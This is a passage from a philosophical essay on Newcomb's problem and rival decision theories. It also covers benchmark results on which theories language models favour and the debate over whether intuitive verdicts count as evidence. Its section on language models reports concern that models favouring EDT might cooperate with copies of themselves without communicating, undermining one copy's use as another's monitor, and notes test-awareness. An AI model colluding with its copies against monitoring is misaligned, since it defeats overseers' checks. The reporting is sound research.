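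A defender of FDT can reply that it is strange for rationality to depend on when the programmer wrote the program, since the finished program does the same thing in both stories and the predictor foresees it equally well. But the date matters to a causal decision theorist because it determines what the programmer can still affect. Saying that the person deliberating now also settles the forecast, without causing it, assumes FDT. The argument from programs can make that assumption feel natural, but it gives a two-boxer who rejects it no new reason to change her mind.

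### Which program a machine is running

The comparison also assumes that a person runs a definite program. MacAskill uses two calculators that differ only in where they put the minus sign to argue that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their outputs. He adds that, on most accounts of computation, a physical system runs an algorithm if we can map the system's states onto the algorithm's steps, and there are usually many possible mappings. Some part of the American economy might happen to fit the steps of the agent's decision procedure. Under FDT, she would then have to consider how the economy would differ if she chose differently, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes.

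The economy is the easier example to answer. We can require a mapping to fit both what the economy did and what it *would* have done with other inputs. An accidental match would almost certainly fail that test. MacAskill allows that a good account of computation might help, but expects that on most accounts the same system would still run many algorithms.

The calculators are a harder case because both interpretations work equally well for every input, and FDT's defenders still have no account of dependence that makes the choice of interpretation irrelevant.

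The matching program avoids the problem because it only has to check whether two files contain the same characters. Players who agree to run the files on the same kind of machine needn't agree on what the programs mean. People have no source code to compare, which is another reason programs are a poor guide to them.

### People and copyable programs

Neal treats programs separately from human participants, who can reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes. A predictor who examines people beforehand has no easy way to foresee a change of mind. If the participant is a program, the predictor can run a copy of it on the same inputs and see what it does. Her forecast will be perfect if the program has no source of randomness.

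Because of this difference, a copyable agent may itself be the test run, which gives it a causal reason to take one box that most people don't have. Someone who judges that an AI should take one box may be responding to this possibility. If so, that judgment is consistent with CDT and doesn't carry over to a person whose predictor relies on library records.

Wei Dai concedes that a purely selfish person should take the empty box in Bomb, and he counts such selfishness as a possible problem for his updateless theory as advice to humans. It is much less of a problem for AI, because a designer has no obvious reason to give a machine purely selfish values. A theory could therefore be right for designing AI even if it is wrong as advice to humans.

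Most of this won't persuade an evidentialist, who thinks it doesn't matter whether the forecast comes from a test run or from statistics, as long as the agent's choice is good evidence of what was forecast. She doesn't need the comparison with programs, which matters most to defenders of FDT because they want the verdict about programs to carry over to people.

### What language models recommend

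People can copy language models exactly and can also test which decision theory the models' answers favor. Researchers usually do this with DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions written mostly by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test correct reasoning about decision problems, such as working out what a theory recommends, and random guessing scores 40 percent on them. Another 130 cover the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box, and have no official right answers.

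Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models with better scores on the first kind of question tended to favour EDT more on the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. Both scores also rose when a model spent longer reasoning. The result matters to Anthropic because models that favour EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

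The questions are a poor test of which theory a model favours, because EDT and FDT agree on most of them and the scoring covers only EDT and CDT. Anthropic therefore looked at Mythos 5's written reasoning and found 102 answers in which it had worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. Its answers therefore matched its own judgement of what FDT recommends in 100 of 102 cases, but no expert checked that judgement.

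FDT doesn't explain every departure from EDT. Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, went through 17 questions on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't fully agree with EDT. By her count, EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them, so on those the model departed from both. She had already set aside 16 other questions that partly measure something else, such as whether the model accepts a particular argument for a theory. Including those 16 probably makes the model look less favourable to EDT than it is.

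Asking models directly which decision theory they prefer gives a clearer result. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 of 100 answers. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, which tested models available in early 2026, reports in its title that they take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion case. That combination fits both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence. Anthropic's system cards for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, have no section on decision theory.

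### Reasoning or training text

If better reasoning leads models to EDT or FDT, that might be some evidence for those theories. A model's answers move towards EDT when it reasons for longer, which is the best sign that better reasoning has this effect. Its training text is the same however long it reasons, so differences in training text between models can't fully explain the pattern. Most of the benchmark's questions are also original, so a model can't answer them just by repeating a published verdict.

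But a model that thinks for longer has more time to recall what people have written as well as to reason. In one answer that Anthropic prints, Mythos 5 responds to a question about a blackmail letter over a possible scandal. It compares the theories competently, then identifies the case as XOR blackmail, names Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, notes that they argue for refusing, and gives "No" as the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may have played a part. The transcript contains both an argument for refusing and the answer that the question's source favoured, but it doesn't show which of these determined the model's answer.

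The models' unanimity about FDT also suggests that they learned the opinion rather than reasoned their way to it. FDT has few academic supporters and an acknowledged gap in its foundations. A reasoner working from the arguments alone might well take one box, but it would be surprising for two models from different companies to choose FDT 200 times out of 200. That would be less surprising if both had learned from online discussions where FDT is popular. The views of human specialists also support this explanation. Specialists would surely do well on questions about what each theory recommends, but nearly three quarters of those in the 2020 PhilPapers survey favoured two boxes, so understanding the theories doesn't lead everyone to EDT.

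The experiment on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, shows that training can change these attitudes without offering any new argument. The researchers had it play Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself, in which cooperating costs a player one point and gives the other player two. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how it would do against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If a share *p* of a large group cooperates, the average scores are roughly

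$$\text{cooperate}:\ 2p-1 \qquad \text{defect}:\ 2p \qquad \text{whole group}:\ p$$

Defecting therefore never scores below the group's average and cooperating never scores above it, so training favours defection. In Greene's terms, this kind of training varies the act and holds the other copies fixed. A designer who compared whole models would have kept the cooperator, because a model whose copies all cooperate earns one point a game and a model whose copies all defect earns nothing.

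After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked in the abstract. On the benchmark's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. The researchers built the games to make this effect easy to find, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Anthropic mentions a similar argument that reinforcement learning should push models towards CDT in general, but the observed trend is towards EDT, so something in how these models are made evidently outweighs any such push.

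A cleaner test would train a capable model on text with all discussion of Newcomb's problem and its relatives removed, then present the cases and the arguments for the first time. The existing benchmark can show little more, because the best models already score close to the maximum. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answers 98 percent of the capability questions correctly. A model can score that well by knowing what every theory recommends, even if its preference for one theory came from the people who wrote about them.

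## When an intuitive verdict counts as evidence

A language model's preference for FDT is weak evidence for the theory if the model learned it from people who write about decision theory. But many of those people formed their own views by judging cases, so we also need to ask how reliable their judgements were.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually defend testing theories against cases by appealing to reflective equilibrium, a method that Nelson Goodman described for logic and John Rawls made famous in ethics. You start with verdicts about particular cases and with general principles that seem plausible. Where they conflict, you revise whichever you are less sure of, until they all fit together. No verdict or principle is exempt from revision, and the ones you keep gain support from fitting the rest.

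Nozick treated the dominance principle in roughly this way. An obvious restriction on it implied that the man with two possible fathers should choose baseball. Nozick kept his verdict that this was absurd and changed the restriction. A theorist can also keep the principle and give up the intuition, as a causal decision theorist does when she decides that her attraction to the million was a mistake.

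*The independence of medical ethics* objects to Rawls's reliance on considered judgements because a judgement can survive reflection without being enlightened, since people are good at reasoning their way to conclusions they already want. Two careful people can also start from different verdicts on Newcomb's problem and reach different theories, each in perfect reflective equilibrium.

### A challenge to starting from verdicts

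In March 2026, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued in *How to not do decision theory backwards* that intuitive verdicts shouldn't count as evidence at all. He imagines a friend who played a dice game at a casino because playing seemed intuitively right. The friend couldn't work out the odds, so he justified playing by giving more probability to the outcomes in which he won. A better reason would be that the game costs $1 and pays $3 if a die lands on an even number, so it gains 50 cents on average. The friend's beliefs about the odds should have determined whether he played, but he chose them to fit his decision. DiGiovanni thinks people make the same mistake when they adopt a decision theory because it tells them to do what they already felt they should do.

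DiGiovanni's argument depends on a distinction he develops in a companion post, *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* Sometimes we treat an intuition as a *predictor* of something else. A chess grandmaster's feeling that White is winning is good evidence, and a beginner's isn't, because the grandmaster has learned from thousands of wins and losses. At other times we report an intuition only to *express* how compelling we find a norm. He thinks it is a category mistake to ask whether an intuition of the second kind is reliable. If someone feels that contradictions can't be true, it would be odd to tell her not to trust that feeling because she has never visited a world with a different logic.

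To judge that you should choose an act is to judge that you have decisive reasons for choosing it. If the verdict justifies anything, DiGiovanni argues, the justification has to come from those reasons, so the verdict can't be one more reason alongside them. A reason, however, can seem compelling without any further support. His example is that if one act would certainly cause better consequences than another, you should prefer it.

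He therefore accepts reflective equilibrium only as a way of finding reasons, and objects to the more common version, in which verdicts and principles support each other directly. He quotes Tanja Rechnitzer's 2022 study, which shows how much weight a verdict can carry in that version. Rechnitzer applies the method to the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The easiest way to make the views under discussion consistent would be to say that the bystander must not divert it. Rechnitzer rules this out, at least at that stage, because the philosopher Judith Thomson has a strong intuition that the bystander may divert it.

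A strong feeling that you should cooperate with your copy could still be a sign that good reasons for cooperating exist, even if you haven't found them. DiGiovanni agrees that this is possible, but asks what would make the feeling a reliable sign. We often react to a case and soon see why, even if a formal theory takes years. But we have very little practice with reasons that remain hidden after long thought, and he can hardly think of an example. Nobody has kept a record of how often such feelings turned out to be right. He says good studies of this would change his mind.

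A small calculation shows what the feeling would have to do. Suppose that after weighing every reason she can state, an agent puts the odds that she should cooperate at 1 to 4. Let *k* be how many times more often she would have this feeling if cooperating were right than if it were wrong, given the reasons already weighed. Then

$$\text{new odds} = k \times \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The feeling changes her mind only if *k* is more than 4. She also has to leave out any part of the feeling that comes from reasons she has already counted, or she will count them twice. In effect, DiGiovanni claims that we have no grounds for putting *k* much above 1.

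The argument depends mostly on this last step. Someone can be justified in believing a verdict before she knows the reasons for it, even though the verdict implies that there are some. A patient can reasonably believe that there are good reasons for an operation because her surgeon recommends it. But the surgeon has a track record, and we have no similar record of how often people's reactions to Newcomb's problem are right.

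Someone's record on decision problems with agreed answers doesn't show whether to trust her intuitions where the theories disagree. The agreed cases are mostly those where EDT, CDT and FDT recommend the same act, so she could get them all right by following any of the three. This is a problem for a reader's suggestion, in the discussion of *When Intuitions Are Useful*, that we test our intuitions where we know the answer and then trust them elsewhere, though that method works for judging distances. *The "unreliability" of epistemic intuitions* similarly distinguishes being right more often than wrong from being trustworthy. Our everyday choices may well be right more often than wrong, but a verdict that is supposed to refute a theory has to be trustworthy.

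### The lesion and the copy

DiGiovanni applies the argument to two verdicts he shares with many readers. He feels strongly that Susan should smoke in the lesion case and that he should cooperate with an exact copy of himself.

The reason for the first verdict seems to be that choosing isn't about "managing the news". Giving up smoking would at best give Susan evidence that she won't have cancer. The reason for the second seems to be that the copy is logically guaranteed to cooperate if and only if he does. But cooperating because of this guarantee also sounds like managing the news, so he has to ask whether the guarantee can justify cooperating in some other way. If it can't, and the independent arguments for EDT are strong enough, he might have to accept that managing the news is sometimes right.

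FDT offers another way to justify cooperating with a copy. If "you" are a decision procedure that runs in both places, you determine what the copy does. DiGiovanni replies that he seems to be a human being, not an algorithm. Wanting to cooperate isn't a good reason to think of a person as an algorithm, though there may be other good reasons. He objects that Levinstein and Soares suggest this view of the agent and then defend FDT mainly by showing that it gets various cases right.

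On his view, the lesion verdict gives us an objection to EDT to examine, but doesn't refute EDT by itself. The copy verdict suggests that evidence is what matters in choosing and that an agent can settle an outcome without physically causing it. Both ideas are worth examining, but the verdict doesn't show that either is true.

The pair supports him in a way he doesn't mention. FDT recommends both acts, and so does EDT if the tickle defence works for Susan but not for the copy. Even a causal decision theorist will do both if she cares a little about her copy. At least three theories can therefore fit these two verdicts, so someone who starts from the verdicts still has to look at the reasons to choose between the theories.

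### Whether reasons are any safer

One could reply that principles rest on intuition too, so if we have no record of success with intuitive verdicts, we have none with principles either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Lewis's remark that "Our 'intuitions' are simply opinions; our philosophical theories are the same." Lewis sees no difference in kind between these opinions except that some are particular and some are general.

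DiGiovanni distinguishes verdicts from reasons because the content of a verdict points to something else for its justification, whereas the content of a reason may not. He grants that his reasons rest on intuition, and he doesn't claim that general intuitions beat particular ones. A reason can be vague or concern a single case.

This answers Lewis only if we accept his account of what expressing a norm involves. A footnote to *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* makes an exception for normative realists, who think there are facts about what people should do that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For a realist, finding a principle compelling is supposed to amount to predicting one of these facts. We can then ask how reliable the feeling is, and nobody has had feedback on that. So the feedback argument counts against a realist's principles as much as her verdicts, and she can't use it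 to favor either.

DiGiovanni's own example of a compelling reason is that you should prefer the act that would certainly cause better consequences. If that always holds, you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since doing so is certain to cause a result $1,000 better than taking one, and you should also take the thousand when playing against your copy. An evidentialist could restrict the principle to cases where the agent knows exactly what each act would lead to, but she needs a reason to do so. If her only motive is to avoid defecting against the copy, she is using a verdict to correct a principle. She may find independent support for the restriction, but until she does, starting from reasons favours CDT here, and many people will see that as grounds for doubting the reason.

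A second reply is that verdicts may reflect reasons we can't state. Stich and Tobia's *Intuition and Its Critics* describes, for example, how linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition ask people whether a sentence is grammatical. Speakers answer at once, even if the sentence is new to them and they can't state the rule it breaks. The linguists treat these answers as evidence about rules that speakers use unconsciously.

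Grammar is a special case, though, because the rules of a person's language are whatever she has in her head, so most speakers couldn't have the wrong grammar for their own language. If verdicts on Newcomb's problem work like this, they are evidence about the rule a person tacitly follows when choosing, or about her concept of a rational choice. Stich and Tobia distinguish this use of intuitions from their use as evidence about what knowledge or permissibility really is. A one-boxer and a two-boxer might simply have different concepts, and then neither's verdict would show that the other's theory is false.

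A commenter on DiGiovanni's companion post came close to this position, arguing that his expressive intuitions are about the meanings of words. DiGiovanni replied that someone who knows what "bad" means but can't see why suffering is bad is making a mistake about values, not about language. The same seems true of rationality. People who disagree about the boxes seem to disagree about what to do, and agreeing to use two different words wouldn't end the argument.

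The history of Newcomb's problem doesn't seem to supply the example of a hidden reason that DiGiovanni couldn't find. People wanted to take one box against a near-perfect predictor long before Neal and Aaronson argued that the person choosing might be a simulation. But many people also take one box when nothing suggests a simulation, so their intuition seems to have agreed with the argument by luck.

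The third reply is that decision theories are hard to test if we can't use intuitive verdicts. Decision theorists do use them this way. Rachael Briggs, whom DiGiovanni quotes, wrote in 2010 that CDT "yields the right answer" in the smoking lesion case and that EDT doesn't. DiGiovanni agrees that we can't compare winnings instead, because each theory has a different standard for performing well under uncertainty. If we can use neither verdicts nor winnings, a defender of EDT can keep the theory as long as its principles still appeal to her.

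She isn't completely protected, because her principles might conflict and a case can show her what a principle commits her to. Someone may accept that choosing is never about managing the news until she sees that this could mean taking the thousand from her copy. DiGiovanni and a follower of reflective equilibrium will both reconsider the principle in practice, though DiGiovanni can call this discovering something about the principle, while the follower would call it evidence against the principle.

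DiGiovanni and a follower of reflective equilibrium disagree only when the search for reasons has failed. Suppose a causal decision theorist has thought for years about whether to cooperate with her copy. She rejects the evidential argument, doesn't believe that she is an algorithm, and doesn't care about her copy, but she still feels that she ought to cooperate. DiGiovanni would have her set the feeling aside. A follower of reflective equilibrium could keep it and conclude that something is wrong with her theory. Some doubt about CDT seems reasonable, since philosophers have overlooked arguments before. But without a record of such feelings proving right, it is hard to see how this one could outweigh a principle she still finds compelling after years of trying to reject it.

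### Unstable judgements and unusual cases

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about thought experiments in general. For about two decades, experimental philosophers have tested whether people's judgements about famous cases depend on things that shouldn't matter. Stich and Tobia review dozens of these studies. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers' moral judgements depend on the order in which they read the cases, even when most of them know the cases well. Other researchers found that philosophers judge a moral case differently when it is about "you" rather than someone else. This could matter in decision theory, where Bomb is about "you" and the psychopath button is about Paul. Philosophers' judgements about knowledge also varied with their native language, although they all read the cases in English.

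The truth about these cases doesn't depend on their order or on the reader's first language, so some of the judgements must be wrong. Not every finding has held up. One of the earliest, that American students of East Asian and European background differ in their judgements about knowledge, has drawn several challenges. Stich and Tobia also reject the conclusion that philosophers should stop using intuitions. Different psychological mechanisms seem to produce judgements about different subjects, so an order effect in moral cases doesn't show that there is one in Newcomb's problem. The best evidence about Newcomb's problem is still the few direct studies of how people choose in it.

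In his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Edouard Machery draws a much stronger conclusion. He thinks philosophers should give up the "method of cases", in which they judge what is true in an imagined situation and use that judgement to test a claim about what must always be true. For example, philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief until Edmund Gettier described people who had a justified true belief but didn't seem to know. Machery thinks such judgements are the same kind that we make about people in a novel or a newspaper article, rather than the product of a special faculty of intuition. He doesn't doubt judgements of that kind in general.

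Machery has to explain why ordinary judgement fails in philosophy. Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, lists the three "disturbing characteristics" of philosophers' cases that Machery blames: the cases are unusual, they separate properties that normally go together, and their irrelevant details are hard to tell from the features that matter. Machery thinks philosophers can't avoid such cases, because rival theories usually agree about ordinary ones.

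This fits decision theory closely, because EDT and CDT can disagree only when what an act is evidence for differs from what it causes. If Machery is right, that difference is a reason to distrust our verdict on a case, even though the case needs it to test the theories.

Cappelen replies that an unusual case can be very easy to judge. In his example, two pink elephants, one orange elephant and one grey elephant are in a room, and seven more orange ones walk in. Nobody has seen this, but everyone can work out that there are now eight orange elephants. Machery had said that an odd feature does no harm if it isn't "germane" to the judgement, but the odd colours are germane here, because the question is how many elephants are orange. Cappelen also notes that Machery needs to be good at judging which cases are unusual, and that this itself requires judgements about unusual cases.

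Cappelen seems to be right about unusualness. The letter about termites is as strange as anything in decision theory, yet a reader can work through it in a few minutes. He says that his criticism extends to the other two characteristics but doesn't explain how, and the extension isn't obvious. We normally treat strong correlation as a sign of causation, and we are usually right. A reader of Newcomb's problem has to suppress that habit while judging the case, and Greene and colleagues suspect that many people fail to. An orange elephant gives the reader no habit to suppress, because we don't normally use an elephant's colour as a sign of anything else. The fact that a case separates features that normally go together is therefore a better reason to distrust our intuitions about it than its strangeness alone.

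The main advantage of an imagined case can be that it isolates one factor. *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics* (Klampfer 2018) quotes the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan defending imagined cases on this ground. To find out whether intentions matter morally, McMahan would describe two agents who make the same movements with the same results, where only one intends the harm. He would avoid real examples because they bring in historical associations and other distractions. If most people in many cultures judged the two agents differently, he would count that as some evidence that intentions matter. The lesion case also isolates one factor, since it keeps the correlation between smoking and cancer but removes the causal link.

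Klampfer is not persuaded, and asks what justifies treating answers to the same question as evidence of different things. If pollsters ask whether torturing a terrorist to get vital information can be justified, we treat the answers as evidence of public opinion, but if a philosopher asks it as a thought experiment, we are supposed to treat them as evidence about whether such torture can be justified. The same problem applies to surveys about Newcomb's problem. They show what people would do, so someone who uses them to support a theory must also argue that people tend to be right about this sort of choice.

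### The defence from expertise

Many philosophers reply that only trained judgement matters, just as we trust a doctor's hunches over a patient's. Stich and Tobia distinguish three claims within this defence.

| Claim about professional philosophers | Evidence, according to Stich and Tobia |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant factors influence them less | Several studies looked for this and none found it, and some order effects appeared only in philosophers |
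| Their judgements are more often true | Michael Devitt tested this in the philosophy of language, and by his own account the experiments failed |
| They know better what their own concepts imply | Nobody has tested it |

None of this is about decision theorists in particular, and they might do better than moral philosophers. They are less likely to misread a case, which is a reason to listen to their arguments about Newcomb's problem, but much less of a reason to count their verdicts as separate evidence. As Cappelen says, philosophers reach their published views slowly and revise them many times, so a specialist's verdict on the problem already reflects her opinion of CDT.

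LSE's *Book Review Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds by Edouard Machery* (2017) reports Machery's further objection that it is dogmatic to keep trusting your judgement about a case when equally competent people disagree. The objection depends on the disputed view that such disagreement should make you less confident. If that view is right, the objection counts most against verdicts on the standard Newcomb problem, where philosophers are divided, and hardly at all against the verdict that Susan should smoke.

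### Concrete cases or reasons alone

Neal and DiGiovanni both distrust people's reactions to a mysterious predictor, but they respond in nearly opposite ways. Neal blames 57 years of disagreement on the failure to describe the problem concretely enough for common sense to clearly apply, so he describes predictors that someone could build. DiGiovanni would use such cases only to find candidate reasons, and would then judge those reasons without considering which acts they recommend.

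Neal's remedy deals with only one of Machery's three complaints. A predictor with library records is less unusual than an oracle, but the case must still separate evidence from causation, because otherwise EDT and CDT would agree and it would test neither. Neal also adds a lot of incidental detail, which can sway readers as well as inform them.

Relying on reasons alone avoids these problems. One of DiGiovanni's examples is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's response to the charge that EDT merely manages the news. Carlsmith asks why, if physics fixes both the past and the future, it is stranger to think of yourself as making a difference to the past than to the future. Anyone can assess this without first deciding how many boxes to take. A causal decision theorist will answer that her choice can cause later events but not earlier ones, even if everything is determined. The two sides can then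 argue about why causation should matter so much, without having to call each other's verdicts crazy.

One person may find it obvious that you should do whatever would bring about the best results, and another that you should do whatever you would be happiest to learn you had done. If they still disagree after hearing each other's arguments, DiGiovanni's method gives them no way to decide between the two views. Klampfer suspends judgement about such general intuitions. He thinks they avoid some of the problems that affect intuitions about imagined cases, but doesn't claim that this makes them trustworthy.

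The two remedies are also connected. Neal's conclusion, like Pollock's, depends on the principle that if you would choose an act whatever you learned, it is the right act before you learn anything. Details about Norwegians and library cards don't support that principle, so Neal has to show that it is compelling in its own right, as DiGiovanni would want.
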